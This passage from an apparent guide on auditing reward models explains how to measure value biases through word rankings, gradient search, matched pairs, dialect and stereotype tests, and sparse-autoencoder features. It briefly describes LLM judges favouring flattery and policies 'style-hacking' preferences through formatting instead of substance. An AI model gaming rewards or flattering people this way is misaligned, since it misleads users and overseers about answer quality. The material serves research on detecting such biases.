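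| Item | Rank among people | Rank across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | about 48 | about 634 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The average Kendall's tau between a reward model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29, which means the two rankings put a randomly chosen pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time. Two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

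The human ranking is only a rough standard for comparison. The site's users are anonymous volunteers who see pictures with the items, and they judge which items "rank higher", which is different from judging which is the "greatest ever". Someone can rank the universe above love because it is bigger. "Black people" is also a strange reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a model might give a low score to any ethnic group. The result would be much stronger evidence of bias against Black people in particular if "White people" ranked far higher in the same list.

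### Longer answers found by search

There are too many possible long answers to score them all, but auditors can search for ones with extreme scores. Christian and colleagues did this by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first developed to find text that breaks a chatbot's safety training. The search starts with any string, estimates which token swaps would raise or lower the reward, tries them and repeats. The estimates come from the reward model's gradients, so the method requires access to the model's weights.

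On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring single-token answer for the greatest thing ever was "LOVE", at 4.6. A search over three-token answers found "LIFE" with a pair of asterisks and a full stop, which scored 9.4. Many of the highest-scoring long answers were ungrammatical and full of emojis. A policy trained without a penalty for drifting from its reference model could end up writing like this.

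The searches also clarified the results for social groups. "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both questions, about the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. A model that rated Jews badly would have scored the word higher as an answer to the second question. The pattern fits a penalty on any mention of the group, which could still do harm by teaching a policy to avoid the subject. The highest-scoring long answers about the worst thing ever said that the question was subjective, so the model favoured not answering it.

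### Building and scoring a matched pair

A matched pair can be used to test a narrower question, such as whether the model gives a higher score to a response that says "fetus" than to one that says "unborn child". The auditor takes a response, changes one feature, checks that nothing else changed and compares the two scores. The auditor can make the change by swapping a word, adding a sentence, applying a set of grammatical rules or having a language model rewrite the response. A language model's rewrite also needs the second pass described earlier, which removes the feature again.

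The check matters because a small edit can require other changes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) describes a test of gendered pronouns in which replacing "she" or "he" with "they" also changed a verb, such as "was" to "were", in 34 of 240 pairs. In the comparison of "they" with "she", the models scored the pairs with a changed verb differently from the rest. An auditor should compare lengths, read a sample of pairs, and ask people who know the feature whether the meaning is the same and both versions sound natural.

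Suppose an auditor replaces "fetus" with "unborn child" in ten answers about abortion and subtracts each original score from the new one. The differences are −0.5, −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2 and 4.3.

| Summary | Value | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of "unborn child" | 20% | "fetus" |
| Log-odds, ln(0.2 / 0.8) | −1.39 | "fetus" |
| Median difference | −0.3 | "fetus" |
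| Mean difference | +0.2 | "unborn child" |
| Cohen's d, the mean divided by the standard deviation | +0.14 | "unborn child" |

A single pair accounts for the conflict, so the auditor should read that pair. Perhaps the word was part of a quotation from a statute, and the swap corrected the quotation. Ten pairs are also too few to draw a conclusion from, because ten flips of a fair coin would split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

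The win rate doesn't measure the size of the score differences. If every difference were −0.001, "unborn child" would never win, but the effect on training would be negligible. The mean and median differences depend on the model's scale, so an auditor can't use them to compare two models. As a control, an auditor can make a change that should not matter, such as replacing "doctor" with "physician", and measure how far the scores move.

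### Adding a sentence about identity

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added a short sentence such as "I am a woman." to the start of a response. They trained reward models on several open datasets and measured how often a response with one prefix beats the same response with another, which should be 50% of the time. They also measured how much accuracy changes when the better and worse responses have different prefixes.

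The main example is a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on Reddit's legal advice forum, with upvotes as the preference signal. The prefix "I am a woman." scored higher than "I am a man." in 90% of cases and higher than no prefix in 99%. The accuracy figures measure how much the prefix mattered when the responses also differed in quality.

| Prefix on the better response | Prefix on the worse response | Accuracy |
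|---|---|---|
| none | none | 79% |
| none | "I am a woman." | 61% |
| "I am a woman." | none | 88% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 70% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 85% |

The prefix "I am a man." also beat no prefix in 93% of cases, so opening with a personal statement probably explains much of the advantage over a bare response. Comparing the two prefixes gives better evidence about gender. An auditor could also test "I am left-handed." to see how much a personal statement unrelated to gender changes the score.

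The direction of the bias depended on the training data. In models trained on Reddit, "I am black." tended to beat the Hispanic and white prefixes, and all three beat no prefix. In models trained on HH-RLHF, no prefix usually did at least as well as any other option, and the white prefix tended to beat the black one, though the racial results were noisier.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes don't resemble ordinary inputs. A chatbot seldom introduces itself as a woman, and the test doesn't cover users who mention that they are women. It does show that a few irrelevant words can outweigh the quality of an answer. To fix this, the researchers added copies of each pair to the training data, with random prefixes and unchanged labels. This greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy, with little loss on normal pairs. Training on racial prefixes also partly protected the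 model against gender prefixes.

### African American Language

Auditors can use dialect to test how a reward model responds to a speaker's identity when the speaker doesn't state it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language with what they call White Mainstream English in 17 reward models. They took 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench and converted the prompts and responses into African American Language, using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

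Converting both responses in a pair to the same dialect made all 17 models less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and a model that had preferred a refusal now preferred an answer that gave out a number. Because both responses were in the same dialect, a preference for one dialect over the other can't explain the drop in accuracy. The models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones, which almost anyone would consider an error.

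Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same response in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, with Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. The gap persisted when the prompt was in African American Language, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer such a user in mainstream English.

People with different values disagree about whether that is a fault. A user may feel that the model treats their language as inferior, or may find it presumptuous for a chatbot to imitate their language. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American Language speakers rated a chatbot using their dialect as less desirable than one using standard English. They conclude that speakers of the dialect should help make the decision.

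### Value judgement or unfamiliar text

A lower score for dialect could reflect annotators' prejudice or the awkwardness of the converted text. Speakers who checked the spelling rules on social media posts rated the conversions 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets in African American Language with mainstream translations. Only six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, while nine preferred African American Language and two had no significant preference.

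The translated text was the African American Language version in the RewardBench pairs and the mainstream version in most of the human-written pairs. It tended to lose in both tests, as it would if the reward models penalised unnatural text. The second test has weaknesses too, since the tweets had no prompts and look little like chatbot answers. Still, it casts doubt on the large preference in the first test as a measure of prejudice. The fall in accuracy is a less doubtful sign of worse service, although clumsy translations may account for part of it.

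The advantage of common words may have a similar cause. Many common words are also positive, and once Christian and colleagues controlled for that, the advantage was significant in only two of the ten models for the best thing and in eight for the worst. An auditor should compare words that are about equally common, since frequency may affect the results of a given test.

Before treating a score gap as a value judgement, an auditor should see whether it holds up under three checks: asking the opposite question, using text that people wrote naturally in both forms, and comparing the gap with the effect of an equally unusual change unrelated to the value. A gap that fails one of these checks can still harm users, but it needs a different fix. Adding more dialect to the training data would help if the gap comes from unfamiliar text, whereas prejudiced labels would need replacing.

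### Flattery, vagueness and other style features

A matched-pair test can compare a model's preferences with people's judgements on the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature and three human judgements per pair. It reports the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, which it calls skew, and the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority, which it calls miscalibration.

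The four reward models, all trained on the same open collection of preference data, disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. The models also preferred lists in about nine cases out of ten, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. Removing the models' preference for lists would therefore have made them less like the people they were supposed to represent.

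The results for flattery show why an auditor needs both measures. Reward models and people each chose the flattering version about half the time, but they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, so they often chose it on different questions. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version much more often, in about 75% to 85% of cases. A developer who replaces a reward model with an LLM judge could therefore introduce a bias towards flattery.

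The researchers traced some preferences to the training data. When only one response in a pair contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and the models had turned this slight tendency into a strong one. To correct this, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it and trained the models on the result. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, mostly because it fell for jargon and vagueness. For flattery it rose to 44.4%, because the models had not been overrating flattery before and now penalised it too much.

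### Stereotypes and averages that cancel

Ghazaryan and Dönmez converted existing datasets on bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning into pairs. They tested 27 models and analysed five leading reward models closely. They tested for stereotypes with StereoSet, which gives a short context with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. The table shows the results for Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded model, as percentages converted from log-odds.

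| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. The gender result also appears in other models. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the reverse. The figure for religion comes from so few pairs that it could be due to chance.

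A second test, Winogender, changes only the pronoun in sentences about people in various occupations. The reward model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between "she" and "he" on this test, although it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet. These results are compatible, because a model that always preferred "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers would also show no overall preference across a balanced set of occupations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude instead that tests of the same bias give conflicting results.

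They also cite ArmoRM's small average gap per occupation, 0.002 points. That gap is hard to interpret because ArmoRM's scores lie in a very narrow range. Christian and colleagues found that its scores for one-word answers had a variance below 0.001, compared with about 12 for another model. An auditor who suspects stereotyping should check which pronoun scores higher for each occupation.

Avoiding stereotypes can conflict with answering sensibly. Four of the five models scored a stereotypical but coherent continuation higher than an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, while InternLM2-7B scored the irrelevant one higher in 56%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez describe this as trading faithfulness to the context for less bias. When they added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B's figure fell to about 13%, so the trade-off may depend on whether the prompt makes the task clear.

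The format mattered even more for ethical reasoning. On correctly matched pairs about everyday morality, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM scored 39.4% with the original prompt and 99.6% with clear instructions. An auditor who used only the original prompt would have reported that a leading reward model prefers wrongdoing.

The five models did well on the other two subjects, safety and social norms. They scored the safe response higher in 84% to 92% of pairs, though discrimination was the weakest safety category for four of them. In 88% to 95% of the social norm pairs, they gave the higher score to the story in which someone follows the norm, although the input didn't state the norm. These figures measure agreement with the people who wrote the datasets, so an auditor who rejects one of their norms would count some of the answers marked correct as faults.

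### Political statements and training on truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used matched statements to look for a political lean in reward models (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024). GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

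The researchers then trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four datasets, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. Even after they removed the small amount of political content, 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset favoured the left-leaning statements. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but both groups of models favoured the right-leaning side on taxation.

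Fulay and colleagues also tested whether style caused the political lean, for example because false statements and right-leaning ones both used more negations. A simple model using only three-word sequences showed a similar lean when trained on the everyday facts, but not when trained on the other three datasets. Style may explain one of the four results, and they leave the cause of the other three open.

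Some pairs may differ in accuracy as well as in values. If a right-leaning statement about climate denies that people are warming the planet, a model trained on science should score it lower. A preference between two accurate statements about labour unions would be better evidence of a political lean. To separate political lean from accuracy, an auditor would first have to check the facts in each pair and drop the pairs in which only one statement is accurate.

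The largest Pythia model had 6.9 billion parameters, and the three ready-made reward models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is mainly useful today for its design. Elle's 2025 audit instead took its answer options from opinion surveys, which avoids relying on one language model's idea of what the left and right believe. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results with different prompts suggest also repeating a political test with several wordings before reporting a lean.

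### What a high benchmark rank leaves out

Developers often choose a reward model by its RewardBench ranking. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a Spearman correlation of 0.80 between a model's RewardBench score and its accuracy on safety, morality and ethics. A low score is therefore a good reason to expect failures on those subjects. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, though, the correlation was only 0.48 and not statistically significant, and the model with the highest RewardBench score was not the most accurate on safety, morality or ethics.

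RewardBench rank is a poorer guide to bias. Higher-scoring models avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52) but gender stereotypes less often (−0.37). The correlations for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of base models. Within a family, higher-scoring models did not avoid these stereotypes more often.

Two models can also reach similar ranks with different values. "Unconditional love", "Sports bra" and *Gödel, Escher, Bach* were each the top-scoring answer for the greatest thing ever from a model in RewardBench's top twenty. The benchmark measures how often a model scores the better response in a pair higher, and few of its pairs depend on how the model scores answers to that question or treats an unfamiliar dialect.

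A repair can go unnoticed for the same reason. The extra training in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* sharply reduced the models' preference for jargon and vagueness but barely changed their average RewardBench scores.

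## Inspecting the inside of a reward model

A matched pair can show that a reward model scores "unborn child" lower than "fetus", but not which part of the model lowers the score. An auditor who has the model's weights can look for that part and change it to see whether the score changes too.

A typical reward model turns the prompt and response into a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. It multiplies each number h by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

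r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Anyone with the model can read its weights, but the individual numbers in its hidden state rarely correspond to a concept a person could name. Researchers have therefore tried to replace those numbers with quantities that do, such as honesty or profanity.

### Scores with labels

Some reward models output several named scores and combine them. ArmoRM, one of the models in the pronoun test, has 19. A small gating network sets how much each score counts based on the prompt, so safety could count heavily for a question about explosives and hardly at all for a request for a sonnet. An auditor can see which qualities the developer chose to score and how much each one counts for a given prompt, both of which are value judgements that a single score hides.

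Such models need training data with a separate rating for each quality. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that these ratings are expensive and give annotators more to disagree about. They also point out that a "safety" score doesn't show why a response got a 3.

In an informal forum analysis from 2026, ArmoRM scored 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. Its safety score had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with honesty, 0.84 with harmlessness and 0.83 with truthfulness. If these scores always move together, a developer who raises the weight on safety is also rewarding whatever the honesty score measures.

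The correlations don't prove that the labels are wrong, because honest responses in this dataset may usually be safe as well. To separate the two qualities, an auditor needs responses that are honest but unsafe, such as accurate instructions for breaking into a car, or safe but dishonest, such as a refusal that falsely claims to know nothing about cars.

Labelling a score "helpfulness" implies that it rises with helpfulness and doesn't just follow some other quality. The forum analysis tested this on about 200 pairs of responses chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness. The safety score was higher for the more helpful response in 71% of pairs, compared with 67% for the helpfulness score. The safety score matched the annotators' choice in 85% of RewardBench pairs but only 52% of HH-RLHF pairs, so a label that holds on one dataset may not hold on another.

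This is one unreviewed study, and its HH-RLHF test used the first 800 pairs in the file instead of a random sample. Anyone who repeats it should first check the names of the 19 outputs against the developer's documentation.

### A reward as a sum of features

Zhang and colleagues' own model, SARM, doesn't need separate ratings. It places a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on response embeddings, inside the reward model. They build it in three steps:

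1. They train the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about 50 million passages of web text. They take only the hidden state at the end of each sentence, where the model is more likely to represent the meaning of the whole sentence.
2. They discard the layers above the middle one and attach the autoencoder's encoder in their place. The encoder stays fixed from then on.
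3. They train the remaining layers, and one weight for each feature, on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry penalty.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the encoder has about 65,000 features and keeps at most 192 of them active for any response. The reward is the sum of each active feature's strength z multiplied by its weight w:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

This has the same form as a feed's ranking formula, except that the weights are set by training rather than by the company. GPT-4o then names each feature based on texts that activate it.

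The next table breaks down the rewards of two answers to "Is abortion wrong?" into contributions from three features. The features and numbers are invented. Each cell gives the feature's strength, then its contribution to the reward.

| Invented feature | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives arguments on both sides | +0.5 | 4, adds 2.0 | 3, adds 1.5 |
| Appeals to religious belief | −0.4 | 2, subtracts 0.8 | 0 |
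| Offers further help | +0.2 | 0 | 1, adds 0.2 |
| Reward | | 1.2 | 1.7 |

B scores 0.5 points higher than A, which corresponds to a 62% preference for B, although A covers the arguments more fully. The religious feature lowers A's score by 0.8 points, which is more than the gap. If the auditor sets the feature's weight to 0, A scores 2.0 and wins with a probability of 57%. Responses that don't activate the feature keep their scores.

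The auditor still has to find out why training produced the negative weight. Annotators may have disliked religious arguments in general, or only irrelevant ones, as with sustainability in Community Alignment. A real decomposition would also have up to 192 terms for each response, and three named features might explain only a tenth of the gap, so the auditor should report how much of it the named features account for.

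### Changing a weight

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of edit on safety. They found the feature whose activity best distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and then scored the responses in RewardBench 2. The scores of the correct responses to safety questions rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed.

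The rise was inevitable, since a larger positive weight must raise the score of any response in which the feature is active. The other scores stayed the same, which is a more useful finding because it suggests that the feature is seldom active elsewhere. But that group combined the unsafe responses with responses on every other subject, so a rise in the unsafe responses' scores could have gone unnoticed. An auditor should plot the unsafe responses separately and count how many pairs changed order, since an equal gain for both responses in a pair leaves their order the same.

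### Whether the names hold

The names of SARM's features are guesses based on a sample of texts, and some of the published examples fit the names poorly. The table lists five features from the paper and its 2025 preprint (Zhang, Shi and colleagues), each with one text that activates it.

| GPT-4o's name for the feature | Weight × 10,000 | A text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A sentence about making code reusable |
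| General advice | +7.63 | The same sentence about code |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An invitation to ask more questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | A description of services that steal card details |

The third row matters most for an audit of values. If "ethical considerations" is active whenever a response ends with a friendly offer of help, the model may be rewarding politeness. A developer who raised the weight to get more ethical answers might then get more friendly offers of help.

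GPT-4o rated how consistent each feature's examples were, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of the feature names on new text. Movva and colleagues tested their own features' names on new text, and even the names that passed were rough. For SARM, an auditor could write 50 sentences about ethics and 50 polite closing lines, none taken from the data used to name the feature, and see which ones activate it.

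A feature's name can also correctly identify the subject of a text without indicating the text's attitude towards it. SARM's "profanity" feature is active both for a description of a robot that swears a lot and for the sentence "I made a decision to stop cussing." A feature for religious belief might likewise be active in both a prayer and a joke about prayer. Its weight would then be weak evidence of whether the reward model favours religion.

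### The cost in accuracy

SARM seems to lose little or no accuracy. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model whose developer also made SARM's preference data. SARM did somewhat worse on safety, scoring 91.3 to Skywork's 94.2. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4.

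In a smaller SARM tested in the preprint, cutting the maximum number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered the score only from 62.5 to 62.0. The shorter decompositions would be much easier to check, but the researchers kept the higher limit because it preserves more of the hidden state.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but needs less training because it leaves the language model unchanged. It finds the 128 features active more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. Each feature has a direction in the hidden state, and SparseRM measures how far a response's hidden state points along each of the 256 directions. A small neural network turns these measurements into a score. The reward model needs only about 1,000 labelled pairs for safety and has less than 1% of the trainable parameters of competing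 models.

SparseRM's small network is a drawback for an auditor because the effect of one measurement on the score can depend on the other 255. The auditor can change a measurement and see how the score changes, but can't read a fixed weight for it. SARM's reward, by contrast, splits exactly into one contribution per feature.

Liu and colleagues compared several inputs to the small network, with Gemma 2 9B as the language model. The table shows how often each version picked the preferred response.

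| Input | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

SparseRM almost matches the full hidden state in accuracy, but random directions, which have no names, come within 3 points of it. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features mean what their names suggest, and testing the names requires examining the features themselves.

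### Present in the model or used in the score

Hidden states contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the first for how balanced a response is and the second for how religious it is, and the reward model gives them weights of 1 and 0. An auditor could tell how religious a response is from the second number, but that number would have no effect on the reward.

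Probing shows what information a reward model's hidden states contain. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier to predict a label from the hidden states of a finished reward model, which is left unchanged. Its benchmark, MRMBench, does this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using labels from two existing datasets. In the easier version, the classifier sorts responses into two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

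The best 8-billion-parameter reward model in the paper's main results averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat model it was built from. The largest gain was for harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%. The paper is inconsistent about the chat model baseline, which it contrasts with models trained on preferences, because it also says that the baselines were trained as reward models. If the chat model had no such training, most of what the probes found was already there before reward-model training.

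Some of the other figures may be weak evidence about the models. Five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, as they would if their probes gave the most common label every time. An auditor should always compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of that guess.

Wang and colleagues try to identify which qualities a reward model relies on when it scores a particular response. They cluster the hidden states of labelled examples and measure how far the new response's hidden state is from the centre of each cluster. The reward for a response near the harmlessness clusters, such as a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb, supposedly depends more on harmlessness.

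Distance can't establish this, since it measures how similar the response is to the examples. In the two-number model above, a sermon would lie close to a cluster of religious responses even though the second weight is 0. The distances do seem useful for flagging unfamiliar input. During training, the researchers dropped responses that were far from every cluster. The resulting policy beat its starting point in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with about 57% without the filter and 54.3% when the same number of responses were dropped at random.

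To find out whether the model uses a quality, an auditor has to change the model's internal representation of it and score the response again. In SARM, the auditor sets the feature's strength to 0. In an ordinary reward model, the auditor can edit the hidden state to remove the direction the probe found. If the score stays the same, that direction was present but didn't affect it.

### What preference training changes

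Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, apply such interventions to a policy. They leave Gemma 2 unchanged and train a small adapter that can only strengthen or weaken the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer. At each token the adapter chooses an amount vᵢ for each feature, and the hidden state becomes

h + v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_M d_M

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. The adapter trains on preference pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Because everything it learns passes through the features, the researchers can see which ones it changes.

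A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concern ethics, safety or honesty, and "style" features concern lists, punctuation and other formatting. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the adapter cut the alignment features' share of activity by 54% and raised the style features' share by 256%. To measure how much each group mattered, the researchers switched off the adapter's changes to that group and recorded the training loss, which is lower when the policy fits the preferences better.

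| Changes left in place | Loss, 2 billion parameters | Loss, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All except both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| None (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

Ferrao and colleagues calculate that a style feature mattered on average nearly 37 times as much as an alignment feature in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. They call this "style-hacking", because the policy satisfies the preferences through presentation instead of substance.

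The larger model fits this description less well than the smaller one. With both groups switched off, it keeps about 55% of its improvement over the original model, so a large part of what it learned involves neither style nor alignment features. Switching off both groups also causes a larger loss than the two separate losses added together, so the groups interact and the improvement cannot be divided exactly between them. The sorting of features is approximate, and its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

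The adapter also reduced the larger model's accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to 0%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ordinary SimPO training on the whole model left the mathematics score at 78%. The adapter therefore fits the same preferences in a different way, and it may rely on style more than ordinary training does. When the researchers prevented a new adapter from using style features, the win rate recovered only to 5.6%, so style accounts for at most part of the damage.

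The preference labels came from the ArmoRM framework, not directly from people. A preference for formatting could come from that reward model, the responses it compared or the human judgements behind it. If few of the pairs differed in honesty, the adapter couldn't have learned much about honesty from them.

### Contested values

Most findings from inside these models concern formatting, correctness and avoiding obvious harm. SARM's published features include calculations, compliments, insults and instructions for crime. SparseRM covers safety and truthfulness. MRMBench has no dimension on which religious and secular people would probably disagree. Ferrao and colleagues put ethics, safety and honesty in one group, so their results can't show whether a policy learned to defend abortion rights or the fetus.

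SARM comes closest with its "ethical considerations" feature, which is also active for a suggestion to discuss equality and respect for everyone. The feature has a positive weight, but its examples also include closing pleasantries, so the weight isn't good evidence that the model consistently rewards turning a conversation towards equality. Some people would question such a reward.

An auditor could look for a contested value by starting from matched pairs instead of feature names. For an answer that says "fetus" and a copy that says "unborn child", SARM's formula splits the difference in reward into one term per feature: the feature's weight multiplied by the change in its strength. If the same few features account for most of the gap across a hundred such pairs, the auditor can check what else activates them. They might respond to religious language in general, to emotional language or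 only to the word "child". The auditor could then set those features' weights to 0 and score new pairs to test whether the features produce the gap there too.

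## Tracing a value to the base model or the preference data

Finding the features that lower a reward model's score for "unborn child" doesn't show how the model acquired them. The preference may come from the annotators' labels or from the base model that the developer started with. The source matters because relabelling a few thousand pairs could remove a preference that annotators introduced, but may do little about one that the base model already had.

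### Ten reward models from two families

In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues reused the ten reward models from their 2025 token search. They compared how the Llama-based and Gemma-based models ranked words for agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships) across their 54 questions.

When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "friends" higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43, which the paper calls medium. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family that ranked a category higher would be higher than a random rank from the other family about 61% of the time.

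The two model families also differ in their highest-scoring tokens, which matter most for a policy. In the Gemma-based models, an average of 5 of the top 10 tokens were communion words and none were agency words. In the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words are therefore more common than agency words at the top of both families' rankings, and the Llama-based models favour agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones.

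This comparison alone can't establish that the base model is responsible. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while five of the six Llama-based ones have 8 billion, so size could explain some of the difference. The models also come from five developers, each with its own data and methods. But one developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preferences, and those are the two whose top answers were "love" and "freedom".

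### The same split before preference training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an auditor can ask a base model the same questions and rank the words by probability. Christian and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. They tested the pretrained version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer requests.

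Both versions showed the same split as the reward models. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher for the best thing, and the pattern reversed for the worst. The difference therefore existed before the developers taught the models to follow instructions or anyone trained reward models on them. The test doesn't show which pretraining texts or design choices produced it.

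### Two models read as a reward

To search the whole vocabulary instead of a word list, Christian and colleagues extended the idea of an implicit reward, which DPO uses to compare a policy with its reference model. Any two language models can take those roles. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a token and q the probability that Llama gives it, then

log q − log p

is, up to a constant and a scale factor, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody trained Llama this way, so the reward is only a description of how the models differ.

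The raw ratio fails in practice because most tokens have tiny probabilities, and the ratio between two tiny numbers can be enormous. The numbers below are invented.

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log q − log p | Mixture-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| A scrap of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

By the raw ratio, the scrap of code is the largest difference between the models, although neither would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

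½(p + q)(log q − log p)

This mixture-weighted log-ratio is large only if at least one model is reasonably likely to produce the token. Swapping the two models only flips the sign of each score, so it reverses the ranking.

To test the measure, the researchers trained a known value into a model and tried to recover it. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The fine-tuned model answered all nine held-out questions with one of these words. When the researchers compared it with the original model, all ten words ranked in the top ten by mixture-weighted score. Of the moral word lists they checked, only the authority list scored above zero.

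Christian and colleagues write in the main text that this score outperformed every alternative, but in their appendix a version weighted by q alone recovered the words equally well. They preferred the mixture because it treats the two models symmetrically. The planted value was very crude, since the altered model did little more than recite the words. The test is good evidence that the score can detect a large change in vocabulary, but weaker evidence that it can detect a slight change in outlook.

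Of the 85,517 tokens that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B share, "Freedom" scored furthest towards Llama as an answer for the greatest thing ever. "Love" scored second furthest towards Gemma, behind only the pair of asterisks that marks bold type. One of the largest differences is therefore that Gemma tends to put its answer in bold, and the score doesn't count the word that follows the asterisks. "Friend", presumably the start of "Friendship", is an exception to the split because it scored on Llama's side.

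Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 combinations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size. They say the effect increases with scale, but the larger gap could also mean that larger models answer more confidently. If Llama's probability for "Freedom" in the table rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the score would more than double, to 1.10, even though "Freedom" was already its most probable answer.

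### Training on identical data

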